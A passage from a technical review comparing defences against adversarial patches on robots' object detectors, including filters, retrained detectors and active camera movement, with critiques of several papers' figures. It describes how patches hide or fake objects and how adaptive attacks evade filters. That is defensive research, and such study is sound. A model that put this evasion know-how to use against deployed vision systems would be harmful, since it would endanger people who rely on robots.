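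For a physical test, they printed a 28-centimetre AdvPatch, had volunteers wear it, and filmed them with a handheld camera. They don't define what counts as an attempt, but the success rates appear to be percentages of video frames. With YOLOv3 and no defence, the attack succeeded 29.71% of the time at one metre and 23.38% at three metres. APEX reduced these rates to 3.74% and 1.86%. Jedi, an older method that marks areas of high entropy (roughly, busy and unpredictable texture), did almost as well, at 4.71% and 2.08%. The attack usually failed even without a defence, so this test provides little evidence of how well APEX would work against a printed patch that succeeds in most frames.

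### One test for eleven defences

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they can depend on the size and position of the patch, the photographs and the training of the detector. In Wang and colleagues' test, flower-shaped patches cut the average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN to 18.94. In another team's test of flower patches from the same attack, the same kind of detector scored 79.7.

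In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 11 defences through the same tests. They computed 94 patches, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs. Most of the patches hide people from detectors. Without a defence, average precision over the 11 detectors was 30.74. The best three defences raised it to 76.53 (NutNet), 76.12 (PAD) and 75.94 (NAPGuard). SAC reached 60.88 and Jedi 58.85. APEX is newer and was not tested.

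NutNet uses a network that has learned to reproduce only ordinary images, so it reproduces a patch badly, and the regions with large errors become the mask. Its worst result was 55.79, which was better than the worst result of any of the other eight defences without a proof, including PAD's 40.99.

Two of the attack methods produce patches that look like pictures of dogs. Several defences barely helped against these, and SAC changed average precision by less than 0.2 points. Earlier researchers thought this was because natural-looking patches have much less fine detail than noise-like ones. Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference. They argue instead that the dog patches are statistically far from the ones the defences were trained on. The dog patches were also weak attacks in their tests, leaving average precision at 71 to 73 with no defence. But natural-looking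 patches are not always weaker. In Wang and colleagues' test, they did more damage than the noise-like ones.

More varied training can improve a defense's performance on unfamiliar patches. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, its score on AdvCloak, a patch type left out of the training, rose from 4.17 to 71.29. The same retraining raised the score of Ad-YOLO, a detector with an added class for patches, only from 18.29 to 22.36. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured the gap between familiar and unfamiliar patches on a simpler task, detecting whether an image contains a patch at all. Their best classifiers were about 99% accurate when trained and tested on the same patch. When classifiers were trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one image collection and 76.9% on another. Kumar and Agarwal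 warn that near-perfect scores on familiar patches "can provide a false sense of security". Training on a single patch is a harsh condition, though, and Zheng and colleagues' retraining suggests that a wider selection would narrow the gap.

The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes a patch that makes detectors report a person where there is none. PAD and NutNet eliminated the false detections on all six detectors tested, while SAC made no difference on YOLOv3. Removing false detections may be the more valuable ability for a robot that stores every detection on a map.

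### Attackers who know about the filter

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which could get past most of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and PAD held up best. They attribute PAD's result to the complexity of SAM, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute gradients through it. Rather than attack through SAM, they constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings in content and image quality, hoping that PAD would overlook it. PAD's good result could therefore partly reflect a weaker attack. With more effort, Xu and colleagues' trick of replacing a step that blocks gradients with a smooth function might work here too.

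Jedi resisted adaptive attacks for a different reason. An attacker can evade it by making the patch less busy, but a less busy patch also misleads the detector less. That trade-off seems a more dependable source of robustness than missing gradients. Jedi's protection is still limited by how well it handles ordinary attacks, against which it ranked seventh of the nine unproven defences.

Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three adapted patches. One reduced the number of low-confidence boxes so that APEX would have nothing to crop. Another matched the patch's average colour and contrast to its surroundings, and the third did both. APEX restored detection nearly as well against these as against the ordinary patch. Wang and colleagues argue that such constraints can weaken a patch's statistical traces but can't remove them. As the appendix defines them, none of the three attacks targets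 the edge map or optimises the patch through the whole of APEX. Wang and colleagues also report that the adapted patches take longer to compute, up to 50 seconds per round instead of 18. At 500 rounds that is up to about seven hours, which would probably not deter an attacker willing to print a patch and enter a building.

### Running time

APEX takes 6.94 to 9.21 seconds per image on one A6000, a powerful workstation graphics card. At RTNav's rate of about 15 images a second, roughly 100 more would arrive while APEX processed one. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about 3.5 to 4.6 metres in that time.

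Wang and colleagues reply that the work can run in parallel, and report 1.21 seconds per image on eight cards. But each card handles a different image, so using eight cards increases the number of images finished per minute, while each image still takes about as long to process. A robot waiting to act on the latest view gains almost nothing. Wang and colleagues list real-time speed among the things to improve.

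SAC and NutNet are much faster than PAD. Zheng and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per image for SAC, 71 milliseconds for NutNet and about 32 seconds for PAD. Wang and colleagues timed PAD at 4 to 6 seconds on their own equipment, so these figures are only a rough guide to speeds on a robot's computer.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for the small computers that robots carry. It runs on the ordinary processor, leaving the graphics chip free for the vision model. The filter cuts the image into overlapping squares, calculates how much information each shares with its neighbours, and passes the results to an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that keep splitting the squares into groups. An unusual square ends up alone after only a few splits, so the filter marks it as suspect. It then breaks each suspect square into simpler patterns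 and keeps only the strongest, enough to preserve 85% to 90% of the original variation. Because the filter doesn't blank out these squares, a door marked by mistake would lose detail but might still look like a door.

In one test, a patch reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 79.60% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock raised it to 67.95%. This took 0.20 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin, a common robot computer, and 0.32 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. Finding people in larger images took 0.78 seconds on the Orin and 1.38 seconds on the Nano. On one set of photographs, PatchBlock raised the person-detection score from 14.28% to 92.86%. If these scores are simple proportions, they match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

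Chattopadhyay and colleagues process images in batches of two to four so that both processors stay busy. Batching suits a surveillance archive better than a robot, because the first image in a batch has to wait for the last. They concede that adaptive attackers may reduce the protection, but they did not test any.

### What else the filter erases

PatchBlock, PAD and APEX all use mutual information, but their designers disagree about whether a patch raises or lowers it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it is abnormally high around a patch. The PAD and APEX papers both argue that it should be low, because a patch is unrelated to its surroundings. Yet the formulas printed in both papers assign high heat to areas with high mutual information.

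The likely explanation is that small windows give misleading estimates. If two unrelated windows of 64 pixels each contain no repeated grey levels, every pair of grey levels occurs exactly once, and the formula gives $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits of shared information, although there is none. Two windows on a blank wall give zero. If this is what happens, the heat map mostly responds to busy texture, and homes have plenty of that in bookshelves, curtains and rugs. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues put patches on abstract paintings of people, APEX located 78.41% of the patches but had a false positive rate of 27.52%.

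Jing, Wang and colleagues measured such mistakes directly in *False Positives Matter* (AAAI 2026). They counted a patch as located if the mask covered at least half of it, and an image as wrongly altered if the wrongly marked area was more than a tenth of the correctly marked area. The table shows the results for flower-shaped patches, including those for their own method, SATED.

| Defence | Images wrongly altered | Patches located |
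|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5.90% | 4.11% |
| Jedi | 14.58% | 5.19% |
| PAD | 87.50% | 55.19% |
| NutNet | 99.65% | 85.42% |
| SATED | 1.04% | 84.82% |

NutNet, which ranked first in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, damaged nearly every image. The ranking doesn't reflect this damage because it measures only whether the detector finds people. A program can black out faces and shop windows, as some of these did, and still leave enough of each person to detect. In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues report that NutNet lowered average precision on clean photographs from 92.70 to 89.41, a drop that looks small.

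Jing and colleagues, who led the work on both PAD and SATED, have changed their minds about detection scores. In 2024, they answered the concern about clean images by pointing out that these scores hardly moved and that a clean-up step removes scattered hot spots. They now argue that detection scores alone can't show whether an image is still usable. Zheng and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that detection scores are the right measure and accuracy in locating patches is a poor one. That view is reasonable for a camera that only counts pedestrians, but a navigating robot also needs to see the floor, the doorways and the furniture, so the newer position of Jing and colleagues suits it better.

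SATED tries to avoid these mistakes by reasoning about the scene. It gives a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, the image and a written description of patches as limited in area, meant to mislead a vision model, and out of place in the scene in content or style. The model lists candidates and assesses how each relates to its surroundings. If it finds a connection, such as that between a shop window and a street, it rechecks whether the candidate is a patch. SAM then outlines the confirmed patches, and an image generator paints over them.

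Removing the reconsideration step raised the share of wrongly altered images only slightly, from 0.35% to 1.74% for one patch and from 4.86% to 5.21% for another, and did not change it for a third. Most of the improvement over PAD apparently comes from using a model that recognises ordinary objects. Jing and colleagues mention an adaptive attack that had almost no effect, but don't describe it. They also give no running time, although SATED runs three large models in sequence on every image.

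### The costs for a robot on the move

The harm from a wrong erasure depends on how the robot is built. Zhai and Wang's agent maps obstacles by depth, so a chair that a filter erased from the colour image would stay on the map without its label. The robot wouldn't drive into the chair, but it might search the whole home for a chair it had already passed. An erased obstacle could look like free floor to a robot with only a colour camera.

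The risk is higher for objects that resemble patches. A switched-on television shows a bright picture with sharp edges and no relation to the room, which is close to PAD's definition of a patch. Posters, signs and framed photographs also fit that definition. Erasing a painting would remove the landmark a robot needs to follow the instruction "turn left at the painting". The black rectangle in Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiment indicates the possible damage, but they placed it where it did the most harm, so a randomly misplaced mask should do less.

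APEX limits this risk by working only inside boxes around the objects it protects. If it protected the six kinds of target in Chen and colleagues' test, it would generally leave a sign on an empty wall alone, but it would also miss a patch there. An end-to-end system has no detector to supply the boxes. It isn't clear that APEX would have found Chen and colleagues' patch. That patch lets some of the television show through, which reduces the contrast that the heat maps pick up, and it may push the detector's confidence below 0.1.

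What replaces the erased patch also matters. Zheng and colleagues found that plain black generally works about as well as more elaborate methods. For SATED, however, Jing and colleagues found that painting over one patch gave an average precision of 92.60, compared with 79.30 for black. Black still has an advantage for a robot, because the area is recognisably missing and a mapping program could record it as unknown and have the robot view it again from elsewhere. A convincing stretch of painted wall would not prompt a second look, even if there were a door behind it.

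All these methods also process each frame without using earlier ones. Even if APEX finds a patch at step 40, it has to search from scratch at step 41. Occasional misses do little harm when a patch hides the target, but a single miss may be enough for the attack to succeed when a patch imitates a target. If a filter finds the patch in 82% of views and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten views is $1 - 0.82^{10}$, or about 86%. The patch must still deceive the detector in the missed view, but a filter with a good success rate per image protects against imitation much less than it seems to.

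A robot has information that a single photograph lacks, namely roughly how far it has moved and, from a depth camera, where the suspicious surface is in the room. A program could use this information to carry a mask from frame to frame and only check it, instead of searching for the patch again. A slow method such as APEX could then run once every few seconds while a fast tracker handled the frames in between. None of these papers tests this approach. Carrying a mask forward would also make mistakes last longer, so a door erased by mistake could stay erased for as long as the robot kept it in view.

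## Training the object detector to recognise patches

A filter in front of the detector takes time on every frame and can erase things the robot needs. The alternative is to retrain the detector so that it still reports a sofa when the sofa has a patch on it. Almost all the extra work then happens before the robot moves. This approach, adversarial training, shows the network attacked images together with the correct answers. In its full form, the defender computes a new attack on the current network at every training step:

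$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change $\delta$ within the permitted set $B$ that maximises the loss of the detector $f_\theta$ on the image $x$. In the outer minimum, the defender finds parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low despite that change. A version that needs less computation generates a set of patches in advance and pastes them into the training images.

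### One network that reports the patch and the object

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, used the cheaper version and gave the detector a new kind of object to find, the patch itself. They started from YOLOv2, an early member of a family of fast detectors that find every object in a single pass. It divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box is a list of numbers,

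$$(X,\, Y,\, W,\, H,\, P_{obj},\, P_1, \dots, P_n),$$

which give its centre, its width and height, a confidence that it contains some object, and a probability for each of $n$ kinds of object. Ad-YOLO, their detector, adds one more probability at the end, for "patch". Because boxes may overlap, the network can report a person and, inside that box, a patch. It needs no cleaning step, since the training labels for a patched photograph list both, and the network learns to find the person with the patch in place.

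Ji and colleagues computed 200 patches for training and testing, some against the original detector and others against retrained versions. On ordinary photographs, adding the patch class lowered mean average precision only from 73.05 to 72.35, though average precision for chairs fell by three points. With a patch computed against each detector, average precision for people was 33.93 for YOLOv2 and 80.31 for Ad-YOLO.

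The last figure is open to doubt because the attack with full access to Ad-YOLO did less damage than patches that Ji and colleagues had computed against other versions of the detector, which brought Ad-YOLO down to 77.82. This suggests that the optimiser missed stronger patches, possibly because the attack works by lowering $P_{obj}$, the confidence that any object is present, while Ad-YOLO has learned to raise that confidence for the patch. An attacker who knew about the extra class could lower the probability of "person" instead.

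Later tests gave Ad-YOLO lower scores. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method on another detector, Faster R-CNN, and attacked it with full knowledge of the defence. It scored 39.0, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. In Zheng and colleagues' common test, where the patches were not adapted to the defence, Ad-YOLO averaged 63.12, about twice the undefended score, but it gained two points or less against the two kinds of natural-looking patch.

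### Ad_YOLO+ and its training images

Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) extended the idea to a moving camera in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*. Their detector, Ad_YOLO+, uses YOLOv5x, the largest of five sizes of a newer YOLO network, with what they call an additional patch detection layer. Like Ad-YOLO, it has a patch category alongside the ordinary ones.

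The training data combined COCO with attacked images from VisDrone, a dataset of drone images. A YOLOv5 detector first located the objects in each drone image. A program then pasted square patches onto them, each scaled to 30% of the area of the object's bounding box and rotated where necessary, so that the training data included patches of many sizes in many places. The network was first trained on COCO without the patch layer, and then on batches of 80% clean and 20% attacked images. The clean majority helps to preserve accuracy when no patch is present.

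The main results are 85.4% clean accuracy on COCO and 74.63% "provable" accuracy on the combined COCO and VisDrone images. Both figures are hard to interpret because the paper also gives 74.63 as the mean average precision on COCO's test photographs, with no mention of patches, and 85.4% as the strength of the attack on an unprotected YOLOv5x.

Gu and colleagues also report that Ad_YOLO+ improves on its predecessor by 2.28 points in provable accuracy and 2.61 points in clean accuracy. These gains equal the differences between 74.63 and two baselines in the same table, 72.35 for Ad-YOLO and 72.02 for YOLOv5x. But the table provides no evidence of either gain, because nearly all its baseline figures match ones Ji and colleagues published four years earlier for detectors built on YOLOv2 and tested on different photographs. The old score for aeroplanes is now listed as the score for giraffes,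 and 72.02 was originally YOLOv2's score for televisions.

### Following a car in a simulator

The tests in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, are closer to navigation. A controller uses the detector's output to follow a target car at a set distance, and stops following if the detector misses the car. The loop is therefore closed, although the task is to keep a known object in view, not find one in an unfamiliar building. Gu and colleagues ran 30 rounds, including a driving vehicle with a moving target and a drone with a stationary one.

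With a patch covering 30% of the target's box, Ad_YOLO+ reached 80.18% robust accuracy on the stationary target and 78.47% on the moving one. Accuracy fell sharply when the patch covered 50%. In the paper's example runs, the vehicle kept its target with Ad_YOLO+, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 30 rounds ended that way. The abstract mentions a lower attack success rate but doesn't give a figure.

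Gu and colleagues call the attack adaptive because a program moves and resizes the patch in every frame to fit the target, not because the attacker adapts to the defence. They computed the patches against ordinary YOLOv5 networks and describe no patch optimised against Ad_YOLO+. The program pastes the patch into the camera image after a first detector has found the car, so, unlike a printed patch, it always faces the camera squarely.

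The choice of attacked network matters because, in the paper's own measurements, a patch computed for one size of YOLOv5 cut that network's average precision by 59% to 91% but reduced the other sizes' precision by less than 1%. Patches this specific may fail against Ad_YOLO+ simply because retraining changed its parameters. The same problem affects a comparison in which the attacked target scored 8.76 with the small YOLOv5s and 71.44 with Ad_YOLO+. An unprotected YOLOv5x might also have resisted a patch made for YOLOv5s, and the paper doesn't include that control.

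### No proof behind "provable"

Gu and colleagues define provable robust accuracy as the share of test images on which the model is mathematically guaranteed to keep its prediction under attack. They cite *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) for the measure. In that work, a procedure checks each object, and a theorem guarantees that if the object passes, the system will either detect part of it or raise an alarm, whatever pattern the attacker prints within the stated limits.

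Gu and colleagues say they implemented a verification procedure, but they give no theorem and no check of this kind. Their scores also vary with the pattern on the patch, which guaranteed scores couldn't do, because a guarantee for a given patch size covers every pattern of that size. The score of Ad_YOLO+ ranged from 64.34% to 68.03% depending on which YOLOv5 network had produced the patch. It fell further for patches computed from other image collections, including COCO and ImageNet, and on some kinds of object the detector failed to find those patches at all. "Provable accuracy" in this paper is best read as measured accuracy against the patches tested.

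### PBCAT's mixture of patches and faint noise

PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) uses the full form of adversarial training and has no patch class. Li, Zhu and colleagues wanted one detector to withstand both patches and adversarial textures, which are computed patterns that cover most of an object's surface, such as a pattern over a whole outfit. Robots could also encounter such textures, like the one on the mustard bottle that drew in a robot gripper.

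The obvious approach would be to train on larger patches, but that worked badly. When they doubled the width of the training patches, the score against one texture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that a large, strong pattern destroys so much of the object that the network has too little left to learn from. PBCAT instead adds two changes to each training image:

$$\delta = \text{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\; x) + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

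The first term, $\delta_p$, is a strong pattern that the mask $M$ limits to parts of the object. The second, $\delta_g$, is noise over the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The noise exposes every part of the image to attack during training while leaving the objects recognisable.

To place the local pattern, the program picks a random square near the middle of an object's box. The position has to vary because the network could otherwise learn to work out the box from the patch. The program divides the square into 64 cells, measures how strongly the detector's loss responds to changes in each one, and applies the pattern only to the most sensitive half. Half of the objects get no local pattern, so that the network also trains on clean ones.

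Computing a strong attack for every image would normally multiply the training time. PBCAT avoids most of this extra time by using each backward pass, which traces the loss back through the network, to update both the attack and the detector's parameters. It repeats this several times on the same batch.

The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people when attackers know the defence. AdvPatch is a square patch, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing textures. "Noise only" is an earlier adversarial training method that does not use patches.

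| Training or defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on noise alone gave far more protection against textures than SAC did. In a separate comparison, training on square patches alone gave no protection. The detector scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the sensitive cells raised it to 77.6. This result counts against the Ad-YOLO approach, which relies on examples of patches, although Ji and colleagues used a different detector and different patches.

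Most of these tests were digital. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested physical attacks with four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and report that the retrained detector found the people in most frames while the original often missed them. They also attacked all 80 kinds of object in COCO, which matters more for a robot looking for furniture. Patches covering 1% to 5% of each object's box reduced the undefended detector's score to 18.4. According to the appendix of *PBCAT*, noise training raised the score to 30.7 and PBCAT raised it to 37.8, which is a real gain but still leaves many objects undetected.

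### What the training costs

On eight RTX 3090 graphics cards, PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 hours for noise training. Two other detectors took 38 hours instead of 26, and 48 instead of 32. These times exclude the earlier adversarial training of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, on a large collection of labelled photographs. Backbones trained this way are available for standard designs but not for the custom ones in YOLO detectors, so Li, Zhu and colleagues left YOLO out. Many robots use YOLO for its speed, and their builders would have to train the backbone themselves before using PBCAT.

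The 0.8-point loss of clean accuracy in the table is small, but it was measured on people, who are an easy case. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, developed the training recipe that PBCAT builds on and tested it on 20 kinds of object, including chairs, sofas, plants and televisions. Clean average precision fell from 80.4 to 69.7, and to 58.5 with an ordinary backbone, which is why the earlier stage matters. They trained against noise twice as strong as PBCAT's, so PBCAT's loss on furniture is probably smaller, but it would affect every search a robot makes, including the vast majority with no attacker.

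Gu and colleagues report that training Ad_YOLO+ took 6.23 hours per pass through the data on one older graphics card, and they planned 300 passes. At that rate, a full run would take about 78 days, though more or newer cards would shorten it.

### Retraining for the next patch

An attacker can respond to a retrained detector by computing a new patch against it. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle over five rounds of retraining, using YOLOv10 and photographs of people. Each new patch took about 3.5 hours to compute on one graphics card. The defender then had to retrain the detector for 100 passes through the COCO dataset.

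Clean accuracy stayed at 58 to 59 throughout, but robustness recovered only partly. When the defender trained on a single new patch each round, attacks still lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares of the same size did. Training on three new patches worked better, but the detectors began to lose their resistance to patches from the round before. Keeping all the old patches in the training set fixed this. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough, but warn that other settings might change the results. Their defender used ready-made patches, as Ji and colleagues did, so PBCAT, which computes new attacks throughout training, might still do better.

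Claims of robustness in this field have also failed under slightly stronger attacks. Li, Chen and Hu retested a detector whose designers had reported a score of 41.5 under attack. They kept the same limit on the noise but used smaller attack steps, and the score fell to 0.7. PBCAT's scores come from attackers with full access to its gradients, which makes them more credible than those of Ad_YOLO+, but a better attack could still lower them.

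### The trade for a robot

Speed is the strongest argument for this approach. Ad_YOLO+ processes 18 images a second, about the same as YOLOv5x without the defence. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 3 centimetres in the 56 milliseconds each image takes. PBCAT changes only the detector's parameters, so it should add no delay. The speed advantage is smaller for a robot that currently uses a light detector, because in practice the defence required one of the larger networks. Gu and colleagues' versions based on the two smallest YOLOv5 networks ran at 48 and 60 images a second, but their mean average precision was below 0.2%.

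False alarms also do less harm with a retrained detector than with a filter. If Ad_YOLO+ reports a switched-on television as a patch, the image stays intact and the network can still report the television as well. A robot could even use the patch box to mark that spot on its map and treat later detections there as less reliable. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested this, or measured how often the detector mistook posters and screens for patches.

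The object-search agent that Chen and colleagues attacked would be a good system on which to test PBCAT. Its detector, Mask R-CNN, extends Faster R-CNN, and even partial robustness could prevent many searches from failing, since one detection can be enough for a search to succeed. The test would need to use patches computed against the retrained detector and count searches that fail in scenes without patches because the detector has become worse at recognising chairs.

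## Moving the camera to gather more views

PBCAT and Ad_YOLO+ work from a single image, but a robot can move and take another. From one step to the side, the patch may look narrower and more of the object may show, and the robot can combine the two views. An active defence chooses its movements to get more informative images. Wu, Yang and colleagues introduced EAD in *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) and describe it as the first active defence against adversarial patches. Yang and colleagues extended it in 2025 as Rein-EAD. All their tests ran in simulation. In most of them, a camera circles one object and the system has to identify or locate it. None of the tests measured whether a robot reaches a destination.

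### A belief that grows with each view

EAD consists of two networks. The perception model takes the new image $o_t$ and the belief $b_{t-1}$, a memory of the views so far, and outputs a prediction $\hat y_t$ and an updated belief:

$$\{\hat y_t,\, b_t\} = f(o_t,\, b_{t-1};\, \theta).$$

The policy model takes the updated belief as input and outputs the next camera movement, $a_t \sim \pi(b_t; \phi)$. The parameters of the two networks are $\theta$ and $\phi$. The camera then moves and takes another image, and the cycle repeats for up to four steps in EAD and 16 in Rein-EAD.

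In the face-recognition version, the belief is a growing list of numbers. An existing recognition network with fixed parameters turns each image into 512 numbers, which EAD appends to the list. A transformer, a type of network that can process sequences, then takes the whole list as input and outputs the next camera movement and one combined description of the face.

Each movement changes only the horizontal and vertical angles from which the camera sees the object. The distance stays the same, so the camera moves over part of a sphere centred on the object.

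Wu and colleagues analyse a policy that always makes the movement expected to reduce uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $\mathcal{H}$, which is zero when only one label is possible and highest when all labels are equally likely. The greedy rule is

$$\pi^g = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\big(U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}}\big),$$

where $U_{\text{before}} = \mathcal{H}(y \mid b_{t-1})$ is the uncertainty about the correct label $y$ given the belief so far, and $U_{\text{after}} = \mathcal{H}(y \mid o_t, b_{t-1})$ is what would remain once the system had also seen $o_t$, the image that the movement would produce. Suppose the first view leaves "television" and "painting" equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a step to the left would shift the odds to 90 to 10, the uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits. If a step to the right would shift them only to 70 to 30, 0.88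 bits would remain, so the greedy rule picks the left.

EAD doesn't calculate these entropies while it runs. Instead, training adjusts the policy to reduce the prediction loss after the next movement. Wu and colleagues prove that the best such policy is the greedy rule, assuming one common type of loss and unlimited data and network capacity.

### Planning several views ahead

Yang and colleagues found that the greedy policy often returned to angles it had already visited, including some where the patch worked well. A greedy policy also ignores benefits that come only after later movements. If a patch fools the network from the front and from slightly to the left, but not from far to the left, the first step left brings no immediate benefit.

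Rein-EAD therefore judges a whole sequence of $H$ movements by the prediction at the end:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y_H,\, y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\hat y_H \mid b_{H-1}, o_H)\big].$$

The average is over scenes, patches and camera paths. The first term is the loss of the final prediction, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises uncertainty in that prediction.

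If the policy received a reward only at the end, it would be hard to tell which of the 16 movements had helped. Yang and colleagues therefore give a reward after every step:

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}(\hat y_{t-1},\, y) - \gamma\, \mathcal{L}(\hat y_t,\, y).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.95, gives later rewards slightly less weight. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the start, rises to 2.5 after the first movement and falls to 0.5 after the second. The first reward is $2.0 - 0.95 \times 2.5 = -0.375$, and the second is $2.5 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = 2.025$. The discounted total is $-0.375 + 0.95 \times 2.025 \approx 1.549$.

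The loss of 2.5 in the middle has no effect on this total. It lowers the first reward and raises the second by an amount that cancels out after discounting, which leaves

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 = \mathcal{L}(\hat y_0, y) - \gamma^2 \mathcal{L}(\hat y_2, y) = 2.0 - 0.9025 \times 0.5 \approx 1.549.$$

The same cancellation works for any number of steps, so the policy can pass through a bad view on the way to a good one without losing reward overall. Yang and colleagues present the reward as equivalent to the multi-step objective, but it covers only the objective's first term. The entropy penalty affects how the perception model is trained and is not part of the policy's reward.

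### Training without a differentiable simulator

To train EAD's policy by gradient descent, a program must calculate how a small change in the camera's turn would have changed the next image, and therefore the loss. That requires a differentiable simulator, which provides the derivatives of the image's pixels with respect to the camera angle. Wu and colleagues used EG3D, a network that generates faces or cars from any angle. Many ordinary renderers, including the one in the driving simulator CARLA, don't provide these derivatives. Even with such a simulator, tracing gradients through just four steps takes nearly 90 gigabytes of graphics card memory.

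Reinforcement learning needs only the reward. The program tries a movement, compares the loss before and after it, and makes well-rewarded movements more likely, so the simulator can be any program that returns an image for a given camera position. In principle a physical robot could supply the images, although the reward requires the correct label for every training scene. The change didn't reduce the computation needed for training. For face recognition, Yang and colleagues list 188 hours of graphics-card time for Rein-EAD and 175 for EAD, although their text describes Rein-EAD as faster.

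### What the efficacy theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that, over a whole run, the best multi-step policy reduces uncertainty about the label at least as much as the greedy policy does. This is nearly true by definition, because they define the multi-step policy as the one with the largest total reduction. The theorem doesn't show how large the advantage is or that training finds this policy.

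The proof also assumes that the belief update is bijective, meaning that the previous belief and the latest image can be recovered exactly from the new belief. The face-recognition version can't meet this condition, because it reduces the 37,632 colour values in each image to 512 numbers. The assumption also contradicts one of the two reasons Yang and colleagues give for why the greedy policy falls behind, which is that such updates lose information. The inequality still holds, because it follows from the definition even without the assumption.

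The theorem's entropy measures the uncertainty of an ideal observer who draws correct conclusions from the images. This matters more for a defence against patches, because a deceived network can be confident and wrong. The classifier that Brown and colleagues deceived gave the label "toaster" with 99% confidence, which leaves at most a small fraction of a bit of entropy if it had only two labels to choose from. A policy that relied on the network's own confidence would be unlikely to gather another view.

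Yang and colleagues' experiment with other rewards is consistent with this. A view-robust patch succeeded on 11.42% of face pairs when they rewarded the policy for lowering the network's uncertainty, without using the correct label, compared with 7.37% under their loss-based reward.

Rein-EAD, which plans ahead, performs only slightly better than EAD in most tests that compare them directly. On generated images of cars, their average precision differed by less than one point under each of four attacks. The more important gain may be that reinforcement learning works in ordinary simulators.

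### Random patches as training material

Wu and colleagues trained EAD with patches whose pixels have uniformly random colours, to avoid computing a new patch for every training image. They argue that, as the number of these patches grows without limit, the set will eventually include every patch that could deceive the network.

No real training run comes close to that limit. A patch covering a tenth of their face images has about 1,250 pixels, or 3,750 colour values. Each value has 256 levels, so there are $256^{3750}$ possible patterns, and a random draw will practically never produce one with large blocks of colour or a recognisable shape. From a little further away, nearly all random patches would blur into a similar grey.

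Wu and colleagues trained a version of PatchZero, a defense that removes patches, on random noise. Against this version, attacks meant to pass one person off as another succeeded on 4.1% of pairs with patches from MIM, which adjusts pixels directly, and on 59.4% with patches from GenAP, which searches among the outputs of an image generator. Training PatchZero on computed patches instead lowered the GenAP rate to 19.1%. Random noise can therefore replace computed patches in training if the attacker's patches look like noise, as MIM's do, but it is a poor substitute for smoother patches like GenAP's.

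EAD resists both kinds, so most of its protection must come from something else. When EAD was trained without patches, a view-robust patch called 3DAdv succeeded on 11.34% of pairs, and an adaptive attack succeeded on 15.63%. Training with random patches reduced these rates to 7.21% and 8.33%. The percentages are consistent with 11 and 15 successes out of about 97 pairs without patch training and 7 and 8 with it, so part of the improvement could be chance.

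Rein-EAD uses patches computed before training starts. A program optimises one for each of about 50,000 face images against the fixed vision network. This took 20 minutes on eight graphics cards. The 3DAdv success rate was 12.77% without these patches, 13.18% with patches from a single gradient step, and 7.37% with patches from many steps.

### Tests on faces

The face-recognition tests give the most detailed evidence about what the movement contributes, although they don't involve navigation. The system has to decide whether two images show the same person. Wu and colleagues rebuilt celebrity photographs as three-dimensional heads and put the patch on a pair of glasses, where it covered 8% of the image. Each pair of identities counts as one attempt. An impersonation attack succeeds if the system accepts a different person as the target, and a dodging attack succeeds if the system fails to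 match two images of the same person.

The table gives success rates from Yang and colleagues' main comparison. SAC and PatchZero appear in the versions trained on computed patches.

| Defence | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Impersonation, worst adaptive attack | Dodging, 3DAdv | Dodging, worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 100.00% | 98.00% | 100.00% |
| SAC | 22.11% | 51.73% | 85.85% | 85.85% |
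| PatchZero | 27.34% | 98.99% | 20.41% | 98.00% |
| EAD | 7.21% | 9.38% | 13.68% | 22.11% |
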